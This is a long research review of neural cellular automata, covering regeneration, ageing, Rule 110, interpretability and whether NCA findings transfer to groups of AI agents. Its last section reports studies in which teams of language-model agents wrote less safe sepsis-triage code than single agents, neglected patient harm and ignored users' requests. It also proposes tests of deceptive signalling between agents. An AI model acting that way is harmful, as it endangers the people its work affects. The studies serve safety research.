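Even in the NCA, the inherited starting values slowly came to resemble the flag more closely during one long run, because genomes earned a small bonus for each step on which the flag was complete. As the starting pattern improved, the cells became less able to withstand noise. Hartl and colleagues suggest that this could be another case of the Baldwin effect.

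### From a cell's energy to a tissue's pattern

The flag cells received no reward during their lives. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) instead evolved an NCA whose cells need energy to survive. Each cell loses energy at every step and gains more the closer its stripe is to the target pattern, a French flag. Its colour depends on how much of a signalling substance it contains, and its network controls how much it passes to its neighbours. Cells can also exchange a "stress" signal that has no built-in effect on colour.

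The algorithm selected tissues for their accuracy over 100 steps. The tissue the researchers studied most closely started entirely blue and reached about 95% accuracy by step 90. At step 110, the researchers turned two columns of its red stripe white, and it repaired them within ten steps. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue died. Accuracy averaged 88% over 1,000 steps, ten times the length used for selection.

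Pio-Lopez and colleagues interpret this as a goal growing in scale, from keeping one cell alive to building a whole pattern. But the design already links the two, because energy depends on how correct the pattern is and every cell can sense its own energy. Each cell also receives the size of its same-coloured group and how far that size is from the target. This information isn't local, so the experiment does not show that cells can develop a shared goal through contact with their neighbours alone. The growing lizard's cells received no such feedback.

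The stress signal was less important than the main example suggests. When the researchers blocked the signal in ten successful tissues, only one died, and three did better. The tissue that depended on the signal adapted best when the target changed during development, scoring 89% against an average of 73% for the other nine. Because only one tissue depended on the signal, its advantage could have another cause.

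The simulated tissue sometimes began to remodel itself long after it had settled, so the team watched 181 headless flatworms for much longer than usual. Four weeks or more after cutting, 22% of the worms began to change shape without a new injury, and most of these grew a normal head. This resemblance does not show that the worms and the NCA remodel for the same reason.

### Ageing after the end of selection

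In *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2025), an evolved NCA forms a smiley face on a 16×16 grid. During selection, the researchers scored the face over its first 35 steps. They then ran the NCA for up to 1,500 steps. Many faces gradually lost one or both eyes, and some lost the mouth, but the round outline usually survived.

The researchers argue that ageing begins because the cells have completed their developmental goal and have no new one. They tested other possible causes by making conditions steadily worse over 1,000 steps.

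| What changed | When the face broke down |
|---|---|
| Noise rose from 0 to 1 | Around step 400 |
| The update probability fell from 1 to 0 | Around step 800 |
| Connections between neighbours closed one by one | Around step 500, with half of them closed |
| Small random changes built up in the network's parameters | Most faces survived, but some broke down early |

Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude that these kinds of damage speed up ageing but are not its main cause. They also state that ageing occurs without noise, yet their standard runs included noise of 0.125 at every step. A run of 1,500 steps without noise would test this claim directly.

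A simpler description of the result is that selection did not act on anything after step 35, so rules that preserve the face for longer had no advantage. The growing models of 2020 drifted for the same reason when training covered only the first 96 steps, and a sample pool largely solved the problem. Evolving the smiley face with selection at random times up to step 1,500 would show whether the same remedy works here.

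The researchers could also restore lost eyes. Whenever fewer than 60% of an organ's cells were correct, they reset some or all of its cells to their starting values. When they reset the whole organ, it dissolved again after about 25 steps. Resetting only the incorrect cells kept the face largely intact for 1,000 steps with 5 to 15 interventions. When they also reset cells around the eyes, 5 or 6 interventions were enough on average.

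The experimenters believe the tissue retains a memory of its missing eyes, because the past states of cells at those locations still helped predict their next states. But this measure does not show what information the cells hold. The experimenters also had to compare the face with the target to decide which cells to reset, so the face's recovery does not show that the tissue could locate the errors itself.

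### Copies that drift

In all these simulations, an outside algorithm copied and mutated the genomes. *Self-replication, spontaneous mutations, and exponential genetic drift in neural cellular automata* (Sinapayen, 2023) instead studied NCA patterns that copy themselves on the grid. According to *Biomaker CA* (2023), the copies vary because of noise in the cell states during replication, and the parameters of the update rule do not have to change.

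The differences accumulate over generations. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) summarises Sinapayen's finding that genetic and visible errors rose together. Repair therefore did not hide inherited errors in these patterns, although it did in the sorting embryos.

Other self-replicating systems mutate the parameters instead. *Biomaker CA* does this because it allows much more variation, though it increases the risk of chaotic drift. The 2026 system gives each cell a network with only 44 parameters and mutates them during copying, which makes it easier to trace differences between patterns back to their genes.

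### Intelligent cells or canalisation

Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, argues that evolution works with cells that are active problem-solvers, because they descend from independent single-celled organisms. Shreesha and Levin propose an "intelligence ratchet", in which repair hides the quality of the genes, so selection can improve only the repair, which then hides the genes even more. They suggest this explains why planarian flatworms have disorderly genomes but regenerate their bodies very reliably.

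Canalisation, an older concept from the biologist Conrad Waddington, explains much of the same evidence. It means that development reaches a stable outcome despite genetic and environmental disturbances, as *On Growth and Form, and Function* describes in its work on resizing patterns through small weight changes. Canalised development hides genetic flaws, so selection against them weakens. If the repair itself reduces fitness, the Baldwin effect can then favour genes that make it unnecessary. These two ideas explain the main results with the sorting embryos without any assumption that the cells are intelligent.

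Shreesha and Levin point out that the Baldwin effect usually concerns learning, whereas their cells do not learn. This difference doesn't change how selection works in their model, because the formula for F is the same whether an embryo gains k/P by learning or by swapping cells.

The ratchet also depends on repair carrying little or no penalty, since a penalty of 0.0001 per swap was enough to reverse it. Shreesha and Levin acknowledge that nobody has measured this penalty in living cells. Planarians may also have disorderly genomes because they can reproduce by splitting, which passes on mutations from the parent's body that most animals would not pass on.

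Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, define a goal as a target position in a space of possible states. A system is competent to the extent that it can reach this target from different starting points by reducing its error. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, so the term alone does not imply awareness or flexible reasoning.

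The claim that cells solve problems needs a test with held-out damage, like the one for regenerating patterns. The NCAs of Hartl, Risi and Levin tolerated more noise than they had evolved with, but only of the same kind. Experimenters could instead move whole blocks of the starting pattern or swap its colours before development begins, using passive cells and untrained networks as controls.

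## Predicting the collective from its update rule

An experimenter with a trained NCA knows every parameter of its update rule and can compute the next step of any grid exactly. Yet researchers found failures such as drift and healing in the wrong colour only by running the automaton for long enough. The rule's thousands of parameters only partly explain this, because even the behaviour of a rule with eight entries can be hard to predict.

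### Rule 110

Rule 110 runs on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, own and right value | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is called 110 because the second row, 01101110, is 110 in binary. A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. A single 1 grows to the left, becoming 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and then 110001 in successive steps.

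Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this table is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* by showing that Rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system. This system has a string of Ys and Ns and a repeating list of strings to add. At each step, it deletes the first symbol of its string, adds the current list entry to the end if that symbol was a Y, and moves to the next entry. With the list "YN, N", the string Y becomes YN, then NN, then N, and then nothing, and the system halts. In Rule 110, moving patterns called gliders represent the symbols, and their collisions carry out the deletions and additions.

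*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a complete recipe for translating any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row for Rule 110. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every machine whether it halts, so no procedure can decide for every starting row whether Rule 110 will ever produce those fourteen values.

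The proof requires an infinite row with a repeating pattern on each side, and exact updates. It also concerns all starting rows together, and many individual rows are easy to predict. A row of zeros, for example, never changes. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the construction covers only certain "admissible" tag systems and starting rows, though these are enough for universality.

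### What undecidability does not rule out

Any question about a fixed number of steps has a computable answer. The value of one cell after t steps depends on the starting values of 2t + 1 cells, and computing it takes t² look-ups in the rule table, or a million for 1,000 steps.

Some automata can be predicted much faster than by simulating every step. For example, if each cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, then after 1,024 steps a cell is 1 exactly when the cells 1,024 places to its left and right had different starting states, so one comparison replaces about a million. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* describes a class of "quasi-linear" automata that a parallel computer can predict t steps ahead in a time that grows only as log t or its square. It also shows that two rules based on voting among neighbours probably have no such shortcut.

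Rule 110 probably has no major shortcut for prediction. Its universality alone did not settle this, because researchers originally thought that it needed exponentially many steps to simulate a Turing machine. Neary and Woods then found a way to do it in polynomial time. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) concludes that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. If a parallel computer of reasonable size could make this prediction in time that grows only as a power of log t, it could similarly speed up every problem that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result still allows smaller savings, and it applies only to the hardest starting rows.

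On a finite grid, even questions about the unlimited future are decidable. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) point out in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* that a machine with S bits of memory has at most 2<sup>S</sup> states, so without randomness it must stop or start repeating itself within 2<sup>S</sup> steps. This limit is too large to help in practice, because a grid of 72×72 cells, each storing sixteen 32-bit numbers, has about 2.65 million bits and therefore up to about 10<sup>799,000</sup> states.

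Random updates turn the finite grid into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Its long-run statistics are also computable, but the time until failure may be more useful to an experimenter. The living-cell mask prevents an empty grid from ever regrowing. If some rare series of skipped updates can kill a lizard from every state it reaches, the lizard will certainly die eventually, even if this typically takes 10<sup>12</sup> steps.

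Noise can also make long-run behaviour easier to predict. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied systems with a finite number of continuous variables that stay within fixed bounds. Some of these systems have long-run statistics that no program can compute, but adding a simple kind of noise makes them computable at almost every noise level. They compare this with weather forecasting: nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next autumn, but the likely range of temperatures is well known. Their theorem assumes noise that can push the state slightly in any direction, so it does not directly cover an NCA whose only randomness comes from skipping updates.

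*Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017) reports that, on infinite grids, most automata seem to lose all information about their starting state under the slightest noise. But Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes his one-dimensional automaton that resists noise through an infinite hierarchy of simulated automata with built-in error correction. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, used Gács's automaton to build one that loses this information at very low noise, retains some of it at slightly higher noise and loses it again at very high noise. This case is artificial, but it shows that experimenters can't assume a system that fails at one noise level will fail at every higher one.

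Training doesn't remove these limits. Gilpin showed that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton, including Rule 110, so no procedure can answer every long-run question about every NCA on an unlimited grid. But a particular trained rule may still be easy to predict. For example, a rule that grows and maintains a lizard pattern may behave very simply from almost every state that matters.

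### Training an NCA to compute

Nobody has yet trained a universal NCA with continuous states. In *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025) describe universality as a goal and report first steps towards it. Besides its changing state, each cell has a fixed list of numbers, which they call its hardware. The hardware determines how the cell weights the outputs of several small networks in the shared rule. One trained rule can copy, rotate, transpose or multiply matrices, depending on the hardware.

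The team then used this rule to run a simple digit classifier, which only has to multiply an image by a matrix of weights. A program outside the grid divided the multiplication into 8×8 blocks and combined the results. Accuracy fell from 84% with the original classifier to about 60% with the NCA version because small errors built up across the blocks. A universal computer has to pass results from one operation to the next without this buildup of errors.

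Zhechev and Walas avoided some of this error by using binary digits. In their adders, each bit is a disc of cells with a radius of four. The average over the disc determines whether the bit counts as 0 or 1, so errors in single cells do little harm. Models trained on numbers of three or more bits got at least 98% of the output bits right when adding numbers of up to eight bits. Training on two-bit numbers worked less well, possibly because a two-bit sum has no middle position through which a carry must pass.

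Addition has a finite list of inputs, so the researchers could test all of them. Eleven of thirteen 4-bit adders gave the right answer for all 256 pairs of numbers, and the other two failed on one pair each. Two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of 65,536 pairs. For the adder with 7 bad pairs, 1,000 random tests would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Exhaustive testing is harder for larger adders, since a 16-bit adder would have more than four billion pairs. It also covers only the chosen number of steps, and most of these adders become unreliable soon after that.

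Another model was trained on a harder task, performing eight operations on 8-bit numbers. After 600,000 training steps, its main result bits were 99.7% correct on average, but it had not learned the final carry for addition or subtraction.

### Small movements in a finished lizard

The rule that grows a lizard has no list of inputs to check, so researchers have looked for structure in its internal activity. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami used a sample pool and damage to train eight lizards, each with about 500 living cells. They let the lizards settle, usually for 1,000 steps, then recorded all sixteen channels.

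In the finished lizards, the cells' values kept changing. They varied over time by about 0.0001 in quiet cells and about 0.01 in the most active ones. The changes continued when every cell updated at every step, so randomly skipped updates do not explain them. They were concentrated in a few small regions, usually near edges and protrusions such as limbs, and these regions were in similar places in all sixteen channels.

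The size of the numbers in a cell's state is a rough guide to where damage will be hardest to repair. When the researchers disturbed each cell separately, the active regions were not the most fragile. The remaining error had a correlation of 0.64 with the size of the numbers and 0.33 with how much they fluctuated. Squaring these correlations shows that size accounts for about 41% of the variation in the error and fluctuation for about 11%.

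To track the whole lizard, the researchers averaged the sixteen channels in each cell and recorded the resulting 500 or so numbers at every step. In lizards whose cells updated with a probability of 0.5 or more, these averages kept returning to similar values. A wound with a radius of five cells moved them far from those values, and they returned over hundreds of steps. This fits an attractor in which the state keeps moving, as Kvalsund and Stovold found in their geckos. But averaging can hide changes that cancel each other out, so the averages could return without every hidden channel returning. The researchers also didn't measure Lyapunov exponents, which would show more directly whether small deviations shrink.

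### Blocking small updates during repair

All these results come from recording or damaging the lizard. To find out whether the small movements contribute to repair, Masumori and colleagues blocked them outside a circle drawn around a wound. Cells inside the circle updated normally, while cells outside could apply an update only if its average size across the channels was above 0.01. The team tested circles with a radius of 5 to 20 cells, with ten trials for each of the eight lizards.

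Repair was significantly worse for every radius up to 13. At a radius of 14, where the circle contained about 74% of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant. Small updates far from a wound therefore help to close it. This is the study's strongest evidence because it comes from changing one part of the process and measuring the effect.

The experiment doesn't show that the fluctuations themselves carry useful signals, because the block also stops small corrections. A distant cell whose channels need to change by 0.5 could normally do so in 50 updates of 0.01, but under the block they would not change at all. A better test would keep the average small change in each cell and remove only its variation over time. The radius of 14 isn't a sharp boundary, since a comparison of eight lizards can miss a small effect.

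### Information flow during repair

The study's measures of information flow are correlational. Transfer entropy measures how much a cell's last state helps predict its neighbour's next state, beyond what the neighbour's own last state provides. In undamaged lizards, prediction was mostly stronger outwards from the active regions than inwards. In the first 20 steps after a wound, prediction was stronger towards the wound in a ring just outside it, and stronger away from the wound further out.

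The researchers interpret the inward flow as correction and the outward flow as information about the damage spreading, but they acknowledge that transfer entropy does not prove a causal connection. Two neighbouring cells read many of the same cells, so one can help to predict the other without affecting it. Because the complete rule is available, an experimenter could measure influence directly by changing one cell slightly, repeating the run with the same random updates and recording how its neighbours differ.

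A second measure divides the information that several inputs provide about an outcome. Information is redundant if each input provides it alone, and synergistic if only the inputs together provide it. If two inputs are always equal, the information they provide is redundant. If an output is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, the information is synergistic, because neither bit alone helps predict the output but both together determine it.

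Masumori and colleagues used a cell's own state and its two Sobel values as inputs, and the cell's next change as the outcome. In resting lizards, synergy was the largest part of the information these inputs gave about the outcome. During repair, redundancy rose and synergy fell. They suggest that overlapping information makes repair more tolerant of errors, but a large wound could also raise redundancy by making all three inputs change together, without improving error tolerance. Adding errors to one input at a time during repair would test their explanation.

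### What hidden channels contain

Hidden channels serve a different purpose in a digit classifier, because the final label should be the same in every cell while the strokes differ from place to place. In *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) trained classifiers with about 9,800 parameters and sixteen channels. One channel held the image, ten held the labels and five were hidden.

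Spatial variance, which is how much the values in a channel differ across the grid, rose quickly in the hidden channels and then levelled off. It stayed close to zero in the label channels, so the cells largely agreed on the label. One hidden channel appeared to mark edges and another the places where strokes cross, and both looked similar when the same digit 4 was half the size.

They also compared the hidden channels using cosine similarity. The average over all pairs approached zero, which they take as evidence that the channels have separate roles. That does not follow, because strongly positive and strongly negative pairs can also average to zero. The analysis covers only one fully trained classifier and one that received help from it, and the descriptions of edges and crossings come from looking at pictures. Erasing one channel during a run and recording which digits the cells then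 misclassify would show whether the cells use that channel as suggested.

The transfer experiments provide better evidence that the hidden channels contain something useful. The researchers trained a "teacher" NCA, ran it on a digit and copied its final hidden channels into a "student" NCA at the student's first step. The student had its own weights and had to learn to use the copied values. In one version, the teacher had trained only on the digits 0 to 5, while the student trained on 1 to 100 examples of each of the ten digits. The student still generalised well.

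The teacher's hidden channels were therefore useful for digits it had not trained on. This makes sense if the channels encode lines, loops and crossings, since a 9 is made of the same parts as the earlier digits. But the student saw examples of every digit, so 6 to 9 were new only to the teacher. Comparing accuracy on 6 to 9 alone with the result from an untrained teacher would show how much the teacher's training contributed.

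### Rules made of logic gates

Another approach is to train a rule that people can read. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues replaced the neural network with logic gates, which take two binary inputs and produce one binary output. There are sixteen possible gates, including AND and XOR. During training, the inputs a and b can take any value between 0 and 1 so that backpropagation can work. AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72 and 0.26 respectively.

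The circuit's wiring stays fixed during training. Each position starts with a weighted mixture of all sixteen gates, and training adjusts the weights. Afterwards the program keeps only the gate with the highest weight at each position, so the finished automaton uses only zeros and ones.

| Task | Bits per cell | Active gates |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 336 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 22, or 5 after removing gates with no effect on the output |
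| Coloured stripes | 64 | 465 |
| Lizard outline | 128 | 577 |

The researchers trained the circuit on all 512 possible neighbourhoods in the Game of Life, and it learned every one, so it will always compute the next step correctly on a grid of any size. This doesn't make Life's long-run patterns any easier to predict. The circuit is also much harder to read than Conway's rules, which take only a few sentences.

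The five-gate checkerboard is the best case for predicting behaviour by reading the rule, yet the researchers found its most interesting behaviour by running it. The pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favoured a direction. It also formed on a grid four times as large and recovered after the researchers temporarily disabled some of the cells. Someone could probably work out the direction of growth by hand from five gates, but that would be far harder with the lizard's 577. Rule 110 shows that even a short rule can produce behaviour that is hard to predict.

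Miotti and colleagues suggest that the number of gates reflects the complexity of the pattern. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in circuit size and cell state size, and the researchers describe removing unused gates only for the checkerboard. They also report that training was unstable and needed a lot of tuning, which makes the method difficult to use for larger tasks.

### Three ways to predict behaviour

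Analysing the update rule itself gives the most general results. For example, an experimenter can use the size of the neighbourhood and the living-cell mask to calculate the maximum speed at which a wound's effect can spread, whatever the state of the grid. The proof that no two-state rule always identifies the majority state is another such result. But the individual weights of a trained network rarely have an obvious meaning, and very different changes to them can resize a picture in the same way.

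Linearising means approximating the rule near an attractor. If δ is a small deviation of the whole grid from its usual course, then

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where the matrix J contains the effect of every number in the present state on every number in the next. For 500 living cells with sixteen channels, J has 64 million entries, but most are zero because each cell reads only nine cells. The program can compute Jδ for one deviation at a time without storing the matrix. If the state keeps moving, J changes from step to step, and the experimenter has to follow δ over a long run, as Kvalsund and Stovold did for their Lyapunov exponents.

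A system with a single number x shows what this method leaves out:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 x(t)(1 − x(t)²)

An update rule for a single variable x can have attractors at 1 and −1, with deviations near each shrinking by about 20% per step. If a disturbance moves x from 1 to 0.1, x returns to 1, but if it moves x to −0.1, x goes to −1. The linear approximation at 1 is the same in both cases and does not show that the other attractor exists. The gecko that healed in the wrong colour may have crossed a similar boundary between attractors.

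Running the automaton captures all of these effects, but only in the cases the experimenter tries. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (95% confidence bound). The lizard's network needs 8,192 multiplications per cell per step, so a run of 4,096 steps on a 72×72 grid takes about 174 billion, which is a small job for a graphics card.

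| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Limits that hold for every state, and exact errors in a single step | Most long-run behaviour | Expert time, which rises quickly with the size of the rule |
| Linearising around the attractor | Growth of small errors, including growth too slow to see | Large wounds, other attractors, and cells crossing the threshold for living | A long run to reach the attractor, then another to follow deviations |
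| Running many simulations | Any failure that occurs in the tested cases | Rare failures and conditions nobody tested | Computing time, which rises as failures become rarer |

An experimenter can also use the rule to choose which simulations to run. A program can adjust a disturbance by backpropagation through the frozen rule to make the final error as large as possible, much as researchers trained adversarial cells. This could find failures that thousands of runs with random wounds would miss, but finding none would not prove that the collective recovers from every disturbance.

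## Judging whether the results apply to groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents are much harder to experiment on than NCAs, so it would be useful if some NCA results also applied to agents. Whether they do depends on how much the two kinds of collective have in common.

### What supporters propose

Levin's group argues that cells are problem-solvers that have to be aligned with a goal of the whole. *On Growth and Form, and Function* says that models of development need small decision-making agents at several scales, "whose presence requires active alignment toward large-scale setpoints". A setpoint is a state that a system works to restore, such as the normal shape of a head. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, by Hartl and colleagues, extends the idea to agents in general. Each agent perceives and acts locally, with an "individual agenda that is aligned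 with, or constrained by, a collective higher-level objective". The higher level changes the conditions under which its parts operate, so each part can follow a local gradient and still contribute to the collective goal.

NCAs make this measurable, because an experimenter can record what each cell does and how close the whole pattern is to its target. In a 2026 review of the field in *Physics of Life Reviews*, Hartl and colleagues describe NCAs as transparent models whose complexity the designer can adjust. They expect AI systems built on the same principles to be more adaptable, resilient and collaborative, and write that this "may be beneficial for the problem of alignment". Researchers could also study such systems with the methods of neuroscience and psychology. No one seems to have published a reply to the review.

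The remark about alignment is only a few sentences long, and Hartl and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. It concerns AI systems that engineers might build on biological principles. Using NCAs to predict how groups of today's language-model agents behave goes beyond what they claim.

"Alignment" also has two meanings. Levin's group calls parts aligned if they serve the goal of the whole, while in AI safety a system is aligned if it does what people intend. A collective can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, after an adversarial takeover, the cells of the red lizard work together well, but they make a picture the original designer did not want.

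A more practical argument for NCAs is that they are far cheaper to run than teams of language-model agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such teams in dozens of scenarios. Running 74 of these scenarios once, using one model for all the agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The researchers note that most of their colleagues cannot afford such experiments. NCAs would therefore be worth using even if they only helped to choose which agent experiments to pay for.

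### Where the two kinds of collective differ

| Feature | Standard NCA | Group of language-model agents | Inference that the difference breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | One network in every cell | Often one model, but with different instructions, tools and memories | Any member can take over from any other |
| Objective | One training error for the whole pattern | Instructions that may come from different users | Members that cooperate in the test will cooperate when their interests differ |
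| Training | All cells together, on the collective result | Usually each model alone, before it joins a group | A member that behaves well alone will behave well in the group |
| Links | Fixed neighbours | Any agent that the software lets them contact, plus shared files | A false signal will spread as far and as fast as it did on the grid |
| Messages | Numbers that neighbours read at each update | Text that can arrive late or go unread | Information sent to a member will affect what it does |
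| Other members | Known only through their current signals | Agents can reason about what others know and want | Members will react to a misleading signal in the same way every time |

For alignment, the most important difference between NCAs and groups of AI agents is how they are trained. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that behave well alone can behave worse in a team. An NCA has no equivalent problem, because its cells learn only as a collective and have no earlier individual good behaviour to lose. The closest test would be to put cells from separately trained NCAs on one grid. Hartl and colleagues warn in their review that NCAs "don't interface well", because different training runs reach the same result through incompatible signals. Language-model agents can read each other's messages, so this test would make groups of them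 look more fragile than they are.

AI agents can share a rule much as the cells of a neural cellular automaton do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices. Each had to send a job to service A, which could complete six jobs, or service B, which could complete two, so the group could complete eight jobs if it split up suitably. When all nine learned of an earlier success at A and chose it, only six jobs were completed and B stayed idle. If each agent had instead chosen A at random with a probability of 0.81, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

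Cells around a symmetrical seed have the same problem, which random updates can solve. A language model's answers also vary randomly, but in this case they vary too little to spread the agents across both services.

### Questions that an NCA can and cannot pose

Some questions about groups of agents can be studied in cellular automata because they depend only on features that both collectives share. An experimenter can silence members to test fault tolerance, give two subgroups mismatched signals to test agreement, or corrupt a few members to see how many others they mislead. The results can suggest what to look for among agents, but the numbers don't apply to them. One or two adversarial cells could mislead the other cells in a digit partly because the digit's strokes are narrow, and a group of agents may have no such bottleneck.

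Conflicting interests are missing from the standard design, because one error trains every cell. An experimenter could add them by giving two groups of cells separate rules and training group g on

L<sub>g</sub> = (1 − c) L<sub>shared</sub> + c L<sub>own,g</sub>

where L<sub>shared</sub> measures the joint result, L<sub>own,g</sub> measures something that only group g gains from, and c sets the strength of the conflict. At c = 0, the groups have the same goal. Raising c step by step would show how much conflict the joint result can withstand. Sakana AI's petri dish already contains several NCAs that each learn to grow at the others' expense, but they have no shared task that could suffer.

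Deception is harder to add. Adversarial cells mislead their neighbours, but a host cell can't choose whether to believe a signal, and its rule is frozen, so it can't learn to trust signals less. A test of deception needs a sender that has private information and gains when the receiver acts on a false signal, and a receiver that can learn how far to trust the sender. EngramNCA's private channels could hold the information. The sender's and receiver's rules would both have to keep learning, and the experimenter would check whether the signals become false only when the sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

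Bargaining requires something to divide, the option to refuse an offer, and a memory of earlier offers. Adding any of these to an NCA makes it more complex, increases the compute it needs, and brings it closer to general multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers already study such conflicts. Experimenting directly on language-model agents is probably a better way to study deception and bargaining.

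### Teams that are less safe than a single agent

In Srinivasan and colleagues' first task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient and discharge costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The 100 test patients include 28 cases, so catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

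The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine running the same model. A manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who had no direct contact with each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs the model wrote alone, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable ones. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

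Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. They used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. A single agent's advantage over the team shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

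This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. For the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one of the five models.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. The specification alone gave a smaller improvement and did not make agents test more often, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious.

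### Agents that serve different users

Srinivasan's agents at least had a common task, whereas Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user and made the users share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served every user.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the coordinator 64%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

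Letting agents message each other had mixed effects. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams scored only 7% in the budget task. But in a task about urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, they succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them. Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough for them to coordinate.

Messages could also arrive too late. In a third environment, agents placed group orders or made bookings, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order. It reached that agent's working text before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 46% of plain reruns and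 in 73% of reruns where the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

### Members that are competent on their own

*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) borrows more directly from cellular automata. It proposes studying groups of small language models by using copies of one frozen model and changing only the number of copies, the links between them, the length of their messages and the procedure they follow. Differences between groups then can't come from changes to the model itself.

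He also points out that a cell in the Game of Life can't do anything useful alone, so any ability of the grid must come from interaction. But a language model can often solve the task by itself, so several copies may do better than one because they have more attempts, even if their messages contribute nothing. A fair test compares the interacting group with independent copies that vote, using the same total compute.

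Voting helps less when the copies make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, N copies are worth about

N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Ferreira measured a ρ of 0.58 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems. Sixteen copies are then worth only 1.65 independent voters, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.72. The formula is somewhat pessimistic for open-ended questions, where wrong answers often differ from each other and the correct one can win with less than half of the votes.

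Three ways of interacting, including debate, each reached 50% accuracy on 60 problems, compared with 52% for a vote using the same amount of compute. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −10 to +7 points, so debate could still be modestly better than voting. The test also used only one small model and one kind of problem.

### Whether NCA results predicted these findings

Nobody appears to have used an NCA to forecast any of these results. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues cite work on NCAs. Ferreira takes a method from NCA research, but his voting formula comes from survey statistics. It is fairer to ask whether someone who knew the NCA experiments would have expected the results.

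The NCA results do apply to late messages. NCA adders also give wrong answers when the experimenter reads them too early, and waiting fixes this, as it did for the group orders. The crowding at service A also fits what happens around a symmetrical seed. But we would expect both problems from distributed computing and game theory, so neither case shows that the NCA was needed.

Singh came closest to making a prediction. He considers the growing delay in larger rings his most consequential result for real systems, because a mismatch that a small group can tolerate may become a serious burden in a large one. The larger teams in *Worse Together* did do worse, but because many agents did not act, not because their protocols were mismatched. Cells can't fail to act in this way, since the experimenter sets how often they update.

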